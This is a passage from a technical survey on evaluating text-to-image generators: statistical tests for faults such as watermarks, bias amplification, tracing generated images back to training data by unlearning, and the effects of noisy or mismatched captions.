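Density and coverage are later variants of precision and recall. Räisä and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran simple sanity checks on measures of all these kinds, and every measure failed many of the checks. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes improved versions. When that paper repeated the checks with the original code, seven results differed because the random seeds had changed. These measures are reasonable for comparing two models on the same reference set, but a recall of 0.6 means little on its own.

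A diversity score usually compares images made from one prompt with different seeds. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), for example, uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Contamination can raise such a score, because a model that draws a cat in one of every ten images for the prompt "dog" produces more varied images than a model that draws only dogs.

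An evaluation should count the fault itself, even if it also uses these measures. Zhang and colleagues trained a BigGAN, an older type of generator, and a diffusion model on the same faces. The two had similar overall quality scores, but the BigGAN matched the training data less closely in how often attributes such as hair colour occurred. For watermarks, the main measure should be the share of images with a watermark, corrected for the detector's error rates. The general scores can help detect side effects.

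### How an average hides a fault

Suppose two models each generate ten images for each of 1,000 prompts, and contamination has ruined one model's images for five of the prompts. The average CLIP score on those five falls from 0.30 to 0.20, but the average over all prompts falls only from 0.3000 to 0.2995.

If single-image scores vary around their prompt's average with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between the two overall averages, each over 10,000 images, has a standard error of 0.03 · √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.0004. A drop of 0.0005 could easily be chance. For one ruined prompt, with 10 images in each average, the standard error is 0.03 · √(2/10) ≈ 0.013, so a drop of 0.10 is more than seven standard errors.

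The investigator should therefore test each prompt separately, but testing 1,000 prompts at the usual 5% level would flag about 50 even if the models were identical. A threshold of six standard errors removes nearly all these false alarms and should still catch most of the prompts whose images were ruined. New images for the flagged prompts can then confirm the result.

### How many images, and how many models

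A rate p measured on n independent images has a standard error of √( p(1 − p)/n ). For a rate of 20% measured on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.2 · 0.8/10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The difference between two models with rates near 20%, each measured on 10,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.57 points, so a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance.

Rare faults need a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each model has to generate about

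n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

images. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For 1% against 2%, this gives 7.84 · (0.0099 + 0.0196)/0.0001, or about 2,300 images per model. For 1% against 1.5%, it gives about 7,700. The 1,000 harmless prompts per model in *No Safe Dose* could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 2.7%.

If none of n sampled images shows the fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a thousand images, that limit is about 0.3%.

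These formulas treat every image as independent, but images from the same prompt tend to share faults. If the correlation between them is 0.3, ten images for each of 1,000 prompts estimate the rate across prompts in general only about as precisely as 10,000/(1 + 9 · 0.3) ≈ 2,700 independent images. For ordinary prompts, it is better to use many prompts with one image each. Prompts near the suspect material need many images each, because the aim is to find which of those prompts fail.

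Differences between training runs are often the larger problem. With k training runs per dose and n images from each, the standard error of the average rate is

√( s²/k + p(1 − p)/(k · n) )

where s is the standard deviation between runs. In *No Safe Dose*, s was about 2 points for the models trained without unsafe images. One such model with 10,000 images gives a standard error of 2.04 points, and generating 100,000 images only lowers it to 2.00. Five models with 1,000 images each bring it down to about 1.0, with a twentieth of the images.

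### Comparing like with like

An investigator with a finished model and its training set may want to know whether the model exaggerates something in the data. The earlier section on predicting the effect described how Seshadri and colleagues found an apparent exaggeration of gender bias in Stable Diffusion that shrank once the training captions resembled the prompts. They call this the bias amplification paradox. Their measure for an occupation is

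amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, the amplification is 15 points with all the training images and zero with only those whose captions leave gender out.

The choice of training images changes T, and the choice of prompt changes G. The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the occupations, for two of the four prompts and for all four together.

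| Training images in the comparison | "A photo of the face of a/an …" | "A portrait photo of a/an …" | All four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All whose captions mention the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

Using training captions similar to the prompt matters for more than measuring gender. Training captions with the word "president" include presidents of companies and local associations, while the model drew heads of state. Selecting training images by keyword therefore means comparing two different groups of people.

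The matching doesn't remove the whole gap. With both restrictions, the gap was still statistically significant for two of the four prompts. When Seshadri and colleagues used training captions without gender words as the prompts, a gap of 2.05 points remained. They left out occupations that leaned towards men in the training images and towards women in the output, or the reverse, so the averages don't include those occupations.

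Later work suggests that image-generation settings may explain part of what is left. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) trained small diffusion models on handwritten digits in which most examples of a digit had the same background colour. The models paired a digit with its usual colour less often than in the training data when guidance was weak and steps were few, but more often when guidance was strong.

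They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". Between 94.9% and 98.7% of the people in the images fitted the stereotype of a male lawyer, depending on the number of steps. The smallest sample had 673 images, which gives a standard error of less than one percentage point at these rates, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. As the number of steps grew, the HPSv2 preference score soon stopped rising, but the bias continued to increase. An investigator who used that score to choose the number of steps would not have noticed the increase in bias.

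Zhang and colleagues, who found only small shifts in clear-cut attributes, avoided both problems by using neither prompts nor guidance. They labelled real and generated images with the same classifier so that many of its errors would cancel out. The real images came from a held-out set, because a classifier may do unusually well on images it learned from. They also measured the shift that random sampling alone would produce, by comparing 10,000 drawn real images with the full held-out set. The generated images showed a much larger shift.

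In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M and counted how often men and women appear in images whose captions contain particular words. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that the bias follows the data, but it doesn't show whether the models amplify it. A model that doubled every imbalance would fit a straight line as well as one that reproduced each imbalance exactly, but with a steeper slope.

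These studies suggest that the trained network is unlikely to amplify common attributes much, but the generation settings can add some amplification. The models in a dose-response experiment should therefore also use the same guidance scale, number of steps and sampling method.

### When the training data is out of reach

Many companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders can only compare their generators' images with real photographs or with other generators' images. Two studies from 2026 do this in detail.

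Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. For each generator, they trained an image classifier on 100,000 generated images of 200 kinds of object, then tested it on real photographs. When the prompts were just the names of the objects, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to perform worse, although those generators scored higher on matching images to prompts.

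The researchers removed one kind of information at a time to find out what was wrong with the images. They used depth maps to test shape, and a classifier that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels to test texture. One filter kept only the coarse content of an image (low frequencies), and another kept only its fine detail (high frequencies). Generated images substituted fairly well for photographs in shape and coarse content, but much less well in texture and fine detail. Several newer models also had high density and low coverage, meaning that their images were concentrated in a small part of the range of real photographs.

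An additional test suggests that the autoencoder, the component that shrinks images before training and expands them afterwards, causes much of the newer generators' loss of detail. The researchers compressed and restored real photographs with a generator's autoencoder, without using the denoiser, and trained classifiers on the results. Much of the loss may therefore not come from training on too many smooth, polished pictures.

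| Classifier trained on | Accuracy, full images | Accuracy, coarse content only | Accuracy, fine detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Photographs through the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Photographs through the SDXL autoencoder | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Photographs through the FLUX autoencoder | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

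Compression alone lowered accuracy on fine detail by about 14 points, and cleaning the denoiser's training set would not recover them. But the drop is nearly the same for the 2022 and 2024 autoencoders, so it doesn't explain why newer generators did worse than older ones.

The prompts may be part of that explanation. Many newer generators learned from long captions, and using detailed captions as prompts raised coverage considerably, most of all for the models that did badly with bare names. It improved texture and fine detail very little. Further training to please human raters could also narrow a model's output. The study did not separate these causes from the effect of the pretraining images.

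Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave the same prompts to four leading open models and trained a classifier to tell which model had made each image. The classifier was right every time on 200 subjects held out from training. People choosing between two models were right 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A small network given only 38 numbers describing each image's texture reached 99.76% accuracy.

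The differences go beyond texture. A classifier trained on images shrunk to 2 by 2 pixels still identified which of four models had made an image 84.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Backgrounds also differed, although the prompts did not specify them. For example, FLUX.2 tended towards warm backgrounds and Qwen-Image towards dark and green ones.

A preference for dark green backgrounds could equally come from the pretraining images, the fine-tuning, the captions, or the generation settings, which Peng and colleagues left at each model's defaults. The autoencoders are a less likely cause, because the accuracy stayed above 99% after all the images went through the same autoencoder.

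Peng and colleagues also ran the classifiers on real photographs to see which generator's images the photographs resemble most. The result depended on the information each classifier used. The classifier for full images gave FLUX.2 an average probability of 89%, the one for simple image statistics slightly favoured HiDream, and the one for object outlines favoured HunyuanImage. The four generators were the only options, so a high probability does not mean that the photographs look much like that generator's images.

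These probes are more informative for someone who can train models. If two models differ only in their training data, a classifier that tells their images apart can reveal an effect that nobody thought to look for. Models trained on the same data with different seeds may also be distinguishable, so the investigator has to try the classifier on such a pair too. Only accuracy clearly above that baseline is evidence that the data had an effect. Finding the images responsible requires the methods in the next section.

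## Tracing a generated image back to training images

A watermark count can show that a generator has a fault, but not which training images caused it. If the images came from twenty websites, an investigator could train twenty models, each leaving out one site. The models in *No Safe Dose* took about 123 GPU-hours each, so twenty would take roughly 2,500 GPU-hours, before any repeats. Data attribution narrows the search with less compute, using the finished model to estimate how much each training image influenced a given generated image.

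### Influence and resemblance

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, define influence counterfactually, by what would happen without the images. A group of training images is influential for a generated image if a model retrained from scratch without the group can no longer reproduce that image. One way to measure this is by the rise in loss:

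influence of S on x̂ = L(x̂; model trained without S) − L(x̂; model trained on everything)

Here S is the group of training images, x̂ is the generated image with its prompt, and L is the average error in denoising it.

Nobody can calculate this for every possible group of images. MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs that researchers often use for such tests, has 118,287 training images. Measuring each image separately would take that many training runs, and measuring every pair would take about 7 billion.

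Searching for training images that look like the generated one takes much less computation than estimating their influence, but it measures only visual similarity. The search ranks the training images in the same order whichever model generated the picture, so it ignores what the model learned from them. A photograph of a red bus may closely resemble a generated bus but have had almost no influence on it, because the model saw ten thousand similar photographs. A watermark on the generated bus may come from photographs of offices, which look nothing like the bus.

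### Making the model forget the generated image

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it forgets something, without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning every training image in turn would still take 118,287 runs, so Wang and colleagues instead make the model forget the generated image, then check which training images it has become worse at denoising. This takes only one round of unlearning per generated image.

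The obvious way to make the model forget is to move its weights in the direction that raises the loss on the generated image fastest, which is the gradient. But this also damages what the model knows about everything else. In their tests, removing the images that this plain method ranked highest had no more effect than removing random ones. They therefore correct the step:

θ′ = θ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ · ∇L(x̂; θ)

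where

- θ stands for the model's weights before the step and θ′ for the weights after it;
- ∇L(x̂; θ) is the gradient of the loss on the generated image;
- F is the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's performance on the training data depends on each weight;
- N is the number of training images, and α sets the size of the step.

The update moves the model towards a higher loss on the generated image, but it changes a weight less the more that weight matters for the whole training set. If two weights have the same gradient but F is 100 for one and 1 for the other, the first changes by a hundredth as much as the second. Wang and colleagues also restricted the update to weights that link the words of the prompt to parts of the image, which improved the rankings further.

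Each training image x then gets a score, which is the rise in its loss:

score(x) = L(x; θ′) − L(x; θ)

If the loss for one photograph rises from 0.120 to 0.126, its score is 0.006. If the loss for another rises from 0.2000 to 0.2001, its score is 0.0001, and the unlearning has hardly affected it.

Reversing the roles works because, for a small step, the score is approximately

score(x) ≈ (α/N) · ∇L(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(x̂)

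Swapping x and x̂ leaves this unchanged, so forgetting the training image and measuring the generated one would give the same result as the reverse, at least to this approximation.

The formula would also give a score to a photograph the model never trained on. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues therefore note in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026) that the reversed method does not establish a causal link from the training image to the generated one. They use a gentler unlearning method that keeps training the model on the original data while it forgets. They also divide each rise in loss by the sum of the two losses, so that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for more than one from 0.5 to 0.6.

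If a fault affects only part of an image, the investigator can limit the forgetting to that part. Wang and colleagues did this with a generated picture of a motorcycle and a stop sign, and got different training images for each object. This might also work for a corner that contains a watermark, though they did not test it.

### A faster version

Unlearning takes 2.28 hours per generated image on MSCOCO with one GPU, mostly because the model has to denoise every training image again. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the ranking of training images that unlearning produces.

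They generated 5,000 images and, for each one, used DINO to find the 10,000 training images that looked most like it. DINO is a network, trained without captions, that turns pictures into lists of numbers. They then ranked these candidates with a version of unlearning that estimates F more accurately. They trained the small network to turn the DINO features of an image and the CLIP features of its caption into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that the embedding of a generated image is close to those of the training images that unlearning ranks highly.

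Once the embeddings of all training images are stored, attributing a new image takes 18.7 milliseconds. This is about 400,000 times faster than unlearning and 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK, an established method that compares gradients and takes 46.7 seconds.

However, preparing the rankings for the fast version took about 1,250 GPU-hours. An investigator with 50 faulty images could run the slow method on all of them in about 114 GPU-hours. The fast version uses less compute only above roughly 550 images, so it suits a company that wants to attribute every image its customers generate.

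The fast version may also miss faults that have spread from one subject to another. About a tenth of the small network's training examples came from outside the 10,000 lookalikes, and the researchers gave all of these the lowest rank. If a generated image of a horse has a watermark, the network would therefore probably rank office photographs near the bottom, even if the watermark came from them.

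### Testing the rankings by retraining

Counterfactual removal tests whether the top-ranked training images influenced the generated image. Wang and colleagues applied it to 110 images generated by a model trained on MSCOCO. For each image and each attribution method, they removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images (0.4% to 3.4% of the set) and retrained from scratch. They then measured how much the loss on the generated image rose, and compared that image with one the retrained model generated from the same prompt and starting noise. Diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to produce nearly the same image from the same noise, so a large change suggests that the removed images mattered.

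| How the removed images were chosen | Time per generated image | Rise in loss, 500 removed (×1,000) | Rise in loss, 1,000 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed | Pixel difference, 4,000 removed (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 11.6 ms | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning, 2024 version | 2.28 h | 5.6 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
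| Unlearning, improved version | 2.28 h | 5.8 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Fast version | 18.7 ms | 5.3 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 6.3 |

Removing random images raises the loss by 3.5, so only the excess over this is due to the choice of images. With 500 images removed, the excess is 2.3 for improved unlearning, 1.8 for its fast version and 1.3 for visual similarity. The fast version therefore has about three quarters of the effect of improved unlearning, and visual similarity has a little over half.

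The fast version has a smaller advantage when judged by the regenerated pictures. After removing 4,000 images, the pixel difference was 6.3 for the fast version and 5.9 for DINO, each with a standard error of about 0.2. After removing 1,000, the two were equal. For investigating visible faults, the fast version may not be much better than a similarity search.

How much influence differs from resemblance also depends on the image collection. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) removed the top-ranked 2% of training images for each generated image and retrained. Their score is 0.5 if this changes the generated images no more than removing random training images does, and 1 if the two sets of results can be told apart perfectly.

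| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Unlearning by Serrà and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Gradient method by Liu and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Fast version of that gradient method | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Visual similarity did little better than chance on paintings but nearly matched unlearning on MSCOCO. Liu and colleagues also found that their gradient method's score on CIFAR-10 fell by about 9% when they added different random noise to each image being compared.

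Retraining Stable Diffusion many times would have cost too much, so Wang and colleagues only checked whether their embedding could predict the ranks from unlearning. For each generated image, they used 100,000 candidates chosen from the 400 million pairs in LAION-400M. They acknowledge that they cannot confirm that the top-ranked images influenced the output. The rankings also reflected the prompt more than the generated image. For one prompt that mentioned owls, the top-ranked training images showed owls, although the generated image had none.

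Faulty training images may be harder to trace than ordinary ones. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) relabelled some of the animals in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, as plants. They trained a diffusion model on the altered set and looked for the sources of its "plant" images. When they searched for the mislabelled animals, 38% of the top ten images from their own method were correct, compared with 34% for D-TRAK and 1% for DAS, another gradient method. When they searched for genuine plants, 96% of their method's top ten were correct. The researchers did not remove the top images and retrain the model, so this test checks only whether those images belong to the right group.

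### A group test for a suspect source

Because single rankings are unreliable, an investigator who suspects a particular source can pool the rankings for many generated images. In a hypothetical example, a stock-photo site supplied 2% of the training set. The investigator picks 50 generated images with a watermark and pairs each with an image without one, made from the same prompt with a different seed. For each of these 100 images, the investigator counts how many of the 100 top-ranked training images came from the site.

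| | Share from the suspect site | Compared with its share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 2% | 1 |
| Top-ranked images for sound outputs | 2.5% | 1.25 times |
| Top-ranked images for faulty outputs | 18% | 9 times |

Fault-free images are needed for comparison because a site with many office photographs could rank highly for any picture of an office. This effect is small here, since the site's share is 7.2 times as high for the faulty outputs as for the fault-free ones from the same prompts.

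To check whether this difference could be due to chance, the investigator should treat each generated image as one observation. The 5,000 top-ranked places in each group are not independent, because the same training image may rank highly for many outputs. The investigator can then randomly swap the labels "faulty" and "sound" within each pair, recalculate the difference, and repeat this several thousand times. If the shuffled differences almost never reach the observed 15.5 points, chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing twenty sites instead of one requires a stricter threshold.

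A clear result shows that the rankings link the site specifically to the faulty outputs, but not that the site caused the watermarks. The site's photographs have watermarks, so they may rank highly just because they resemble the faulty outputs, even if the model learned to produce watermarks from other images. Other sites may also have supplied enough watermarked photographs for the fault to persist without this site's photographs.

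Adding up scores for individual images can also give the wrong answer for a group. For *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 artistic styles, then repeated this with each of 16 styles left out in turn. This showed which of the 16 mattered most for each of 320 generated images. The 2024 unlearning method picked that style 4.7% of the time, compared with 6.3% for random guessing. Image similarity picked it 33.8% of the time.

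Murata and colleagues' own method reached 45.6%. It makes the model forget a whole group of training images and measures how much worse the model then accounts for the generated image. But on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, pooled scores from DAS agreed with retraining almost as often as the group method did (71.6% against 72.7%), so pooling does not always fail. On this dataset, the group method took about two hours and retraining took 208, so the group method is a useful step between the group test and full removal.

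To confirm the cause, the investigator has to remove the site's images and retrain. This takes three kinds of model:

- one trained on the full set;
- one trained without the site's photographs;
- one trained without an equal number of photographs of the same subjects from other sources.

The last one is a control, because removing the site also removes office photographs. Suppose 6% of the full model's images have a watermark. If the rate is 5.8% for the control and 1.2% without the site, the site is responsible for most of the fault. If the rate is still 5.7% without the site, the remaining images are enough to cause the fault, and the site is at most one of several sources. As in a dose-response experiment, each kind of model needs several training runs with different seeds.

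Removing the lowest-ranked images can also test a ranking. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) ranks groups of training images by their value to the model. After the lowest-ranked 20% of a set of Post-Impressionist paintings were removed, the aesthetic score of the generated images rose by 3.6%.

### Spread-out effects, copies and closed data

Many generated images do not depend on any small group of training images. Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40% of the training data, retrained from scratch, and got strikingly similar images from the same seeds. If 100,000 watermarked photographs each slightly increase a model's tendency to produce watermarks, the top 500 are only 0.5% of them. Removing those 500 will probably change nothing visible, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the watermarked photographs are harmless. This problem is not visible in the ranking, which always has a top 500,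 however little those images matter. The fast version of unlearning learns only ranks, so it discards information about how concentrated the influence is.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If a training set contains 50 copies of a picture, removing one and retraining barely changes the model's behavior, so each copy on its own has almost no counterfactual influence, even if the 50 together determine the output. Unlearning gives identical pairs identical scores, so it can rank all 50 highly. The investigator should therefore group near-duplicates before the analysis and remove each group together. In the group test, each group of copies should count once, or a single popular picture could fill half of the top 100.

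All these methods need the training images. Unlearning also needs the model's weights, but knowledge-graph attribution does not. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to list each picture's attributes, such as garment type, material and pattern. It then ranks training images by how many attributes they share with the generated one. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) combines such graphs with image similarity. On paintings, it did better than similarity alone and came closer to gradient methods. A person can read the reasons for each match, but matching by shared attributes still relies on resemblance.

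When a company keeps its training data private, outsiders can at best show that a generated image resembles a suspected source. Aivalis and colleagues compared AI-generated pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, with the studio's films. Such a comparison can find shared motifs, but it cannot show whether the generator was trained on the films. Liu and colleagues caution that even with full access, attribution scores alone do not establish copying. Only the company can remove the suspect images from a closed generator's training data and retrain it.

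## Captions that do not match their images

Removing suspect images won't help if the fault is in the captions. A caption can be wrong, leave out most of what the image shows, or be worded nothing like the prompts users type.

### Random swaps that improved the output

In the best-known experiment on wrong captions, from 2024, Chen and colleagues trained more than 50 models, most from scratch, on two datasets. The models were small by current standards. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes, and CC3M has about 3 million web images with captions. The researchers corrupted 0%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the pairs. On ImageNet they changed the label to a random other class, and on CC3M they swapped captions between randomly chosen pairs.

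Each of the main models then generated 50,000 images at guidance scales from 1.5 to 10. The researchers evaluated the images with FID, precision, recall and the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images cover many classes. They measured variety by the entropy of the compressed images and also computed CLIP scores for CC3M.

Corruption of up to 7.5% improved both quality and variety. As corruption increased further, almost all the measures got worse, although the Inception Score and entropy sometimes stayed above those of the clean model. After 150,000 steps, the ImageNet model trained with 2.5% wrong labels had an FID of 8.98, compared with 10.12 for the model trained with clean labels. The clean model was still slightly ahead at 50,000 steps (20.88 against 21.16), so a shorter experiment could have missed the benefit.

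The published tables list one value per setting, with no range over random seeds. However, a second architecture showed the same pattern, so the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of measures is a bigger limitation. Swapped captions could lead a model to draw good images that don't match their prompts, and neither FID nor the Inception Score would detect the mismatch. The CLIP score, which also improved on CC3M, could detect it, but is too coarse to detect small errors.

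### Why noise in the captions might help

Chen and colleagues argue that slightly unreliable captions keep a model from copying its training images, and copies did become rarer in their experiments. They also prove a version of the claim for a simplified case, in which the images of each class follow a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the denoiser is linear within each class, and there is no guidance. In the proof, they add Gaussian noise of size γ to the label's encoding instead of swapping labels.

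With clean labels, this model generates images with the same mean m and covariance S as the training images of the class. With noisy labels, it generates

mean = m / (1 + γ²)

covariance = S + [ γ² / (1 + γ²) ] · ‖m‖² · I

where I is the identity matrix. The noise makes the label a less reliable guide to the mean, so the model treats part of the mean as random variation. In one dimension, with m = 2, S = 1 and γ = 0.1, the mean falls to 1.98 and the variance rises to 1.04. A wider bell curve has more entropy, and the increase is proportional to γ²d.

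The wider curve is also closer to the true distribution on average, if γ is small. One reason is that a sample tends to understate the spread of its population. The variance of ten images is on average 90% of the true variance, so a little extra spread corrects the error. With a thousand images it is 99.9%, so there is almost no error to correct.

The theory therefore suggests that the benefit fades as collections grow. For a class with n training images, the guaranteed improvement is of order γ²d/n, and the proof requires γ to be at most of order 1/√n. Even with the largest permitted γ, using ten times as many images would cut the guaranteed improvement to a hundredth. Repetition also matters, because a model has more opportunity to memorise images it sees more often. The ImageNet models used each image about 70 times, compared with about one and a half times in the standard i1 run.

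Builders can get the benefit without any wrong captions. Chen and colleagues' method, conditional embedding perturbation, adds fresh noise δ to the encoded caption c at every training step, so the denoiser receives c + δ. In one version, each number in δ is a random value between −γ/√d and γ/√d, where d is now the length of the encoding. With γ = 1 and an encoding of 768 numbers, each number changes by at most 0.036. The table compares this method with others on ImageNet.

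| Training labels | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.44 | 138 |
| Some wrong, the same ones throughout | 8.44 | 140 |
| Some wrong, chosen afresh during training | 8.13 | 143 |
| Clean, with dropout | 8.67 | 146 |
| Clean, with label smoothing | 8.49 | 146 |
| Clean, with uniform noise in the encoding | 7.00 | 171 |
| Clean, with Gaussian noise in the encoding | 6.91 | 181 |

Dropout and label smoothing, two standard ways to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, lowered FID about as much as wrong labels did. This suggests that wrong labels help only as a crude way to prevent overfitting. On CC3M, noise in the encoding lowered FID from 19.85 to 17.93. The smallest improvement, from 23.59 to 22.91, was in a model distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already learned from a far larger collection.

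### Random errors and systematic errors

Random swaps scatter errors across all captions, while a captioning model tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose that 10,000 captions in a collection of a million say "leopard", and 500 of them are wrong. If the errors come from random swaps, the 500 mislabeled images show unrelated things such as sofas, buses and weddings. If they come from a captioning model that mistakes jaguars for leopards, all 500 show jaguars.

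Without guidance, an ideal model would draw the wrong thing for 5% of leopard prompts, whether the mislabelled images are random or all jaguars. Guidance favours images that are more common with the prompt than without it. If the mislabelled images are random, a guidance scale of 2 cuts their share to about 0.003%, by the idealised formula from the section on predicting the effect. If the captioner calls every jaguar a leopard, the jaguars' share stays at 5%, and the model never learns the word "jaguar". The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why random swaps are an unusually mild kind of error.

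Chen and colleagues also tried more realistic corruption. They had GPT-4 introduce errors into captions, and in another test they changed labels only within a limited group of ImageNet classes. Slight corruption still helped in both, but neither test simulates a captioner that makes the same mistake every time.

Such captioners now write most training captions. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that trains on the AI-written caption 80% of the time when an original caption also exists. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes scoring how well each web caption matches its image. If the match is middling, a captioning model writes a new caption from both the image and the old text, which preserves names that the image alone would not reveal.

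According to *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), mid-sized captioning models often miscount objects, invent attributes and misjudge spatial relations, and the generator inherits these errors. Zeng and colleagues trained on ImageNet-22K with captions from five models and found that the choice of captioner substantially affected how well the generator followed prompts. Cropping can add another systematic error, because a caption for the full photograph may mention things outside the crop. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by captioning the cropped image.

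Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, measured how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image. They had two open models caption 400,000 web images and used GPT-4o to check the objects in a sample of 1,000. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of captions and tested it on 800 prompts about position, colour, number and other features.

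| Captions | Objects named per caption | Named objects judged absent | Test prompts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 2.1 | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-7B-v1.6 | 6.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 6.5 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The long captions mention roughly three times as many absent objects as the original text, but also three times as many objects that are in the image. The models trained on them followed prompts somewhat better but had a slightly worse FID (about 27.2 against 26.4). The error rate for the original text is surprisingly high, so GPT-4o may have missed some objects that were there. With 800 prompts, the difference between the two captioners could be due to chance.

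Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment on a modern, recaptioned collection of at least 100 million images, so it is unknown whether a few per cent of wrong captions would still help. A useful repeat would compare random and systematic caption errors at the same rate, and score whether each image matches its prompt.

### Wrong details and missing details

The closest later experiment used video, and its results suggest the opposite. In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-video models on clips of one to three letters moving across a black background. A program drew the clips, so the researchers knew the correct caption for each one and could replace or delete a chosen share of its details. They trained one model for each combination of seven error rates and five omission rates, 35 in total, each on 50,000 clips.

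The models did as well with 1% of the caption details wrong as with perfect captions, but when 5% were wrong, the accuracy of the letters' pixels fell from 12.4 to 6.6 decibels, meaning the squared error nearly quadrupled.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but when 5% of details are wrong, far more than 5% of captions contain a mistake. If a caption gives seven details per letter, the share with at least one mistake is 30% for captions describing one letter, 66% for those describing three, and about half overall. When 1% of details are wrong, about 13% of captions contain a mistake, and there was no harm at that level. Zheng and colleagues also compared each clip with the exact clip its caption described, so their measure detects errors that FID would miss.

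Guidance and fine-tuning repaired only part of the damage. Guidance raised pixel accuracy only from 5.0 to 6.3 decibels when 30% of the details were wrong and another 30% were missing. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clips with correct captions recovered about half of the loss for single letters when 10% of the details had been wrong, and almost none when 50% had been.

Captions with missing details did less harm than captions with wrong ones. When half the details were missing, the models drew the right colour 39% of the time, compared with 21% when half were wrong. When only 10% were missing, fine-tuning completely repaired the damage.

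Models trained on captions without any colour words favoured some colours over others, although all colours were equally common in the training clips. The favoured colours changed with the random seed. Direction of movement stayed balanced because the captions still gave the start and end positions. An unexplained preference in a generator's output may therefore come from something its training captions leave out, even if its training images are balanced. For the same reason, captions that mention a flaw such as blur may help a model keep that flaw out of other images, as the section on blurred and damaged images discusses.

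### Long captions and short prompts

A caption can be accurate and still differ from what users type. Zeng and colleagues trained a model on long captions, and it did badly on GenEval, which uses short prompts. They also trained models on mixtures of long and short captions for the same ImageNet-22K images. The table gives the models' GenEval scores.

| Share of long captions | Original short prompts | Prompts repeated 4 times | Prompts repeated 20 times | Rewritten long prompts |
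|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

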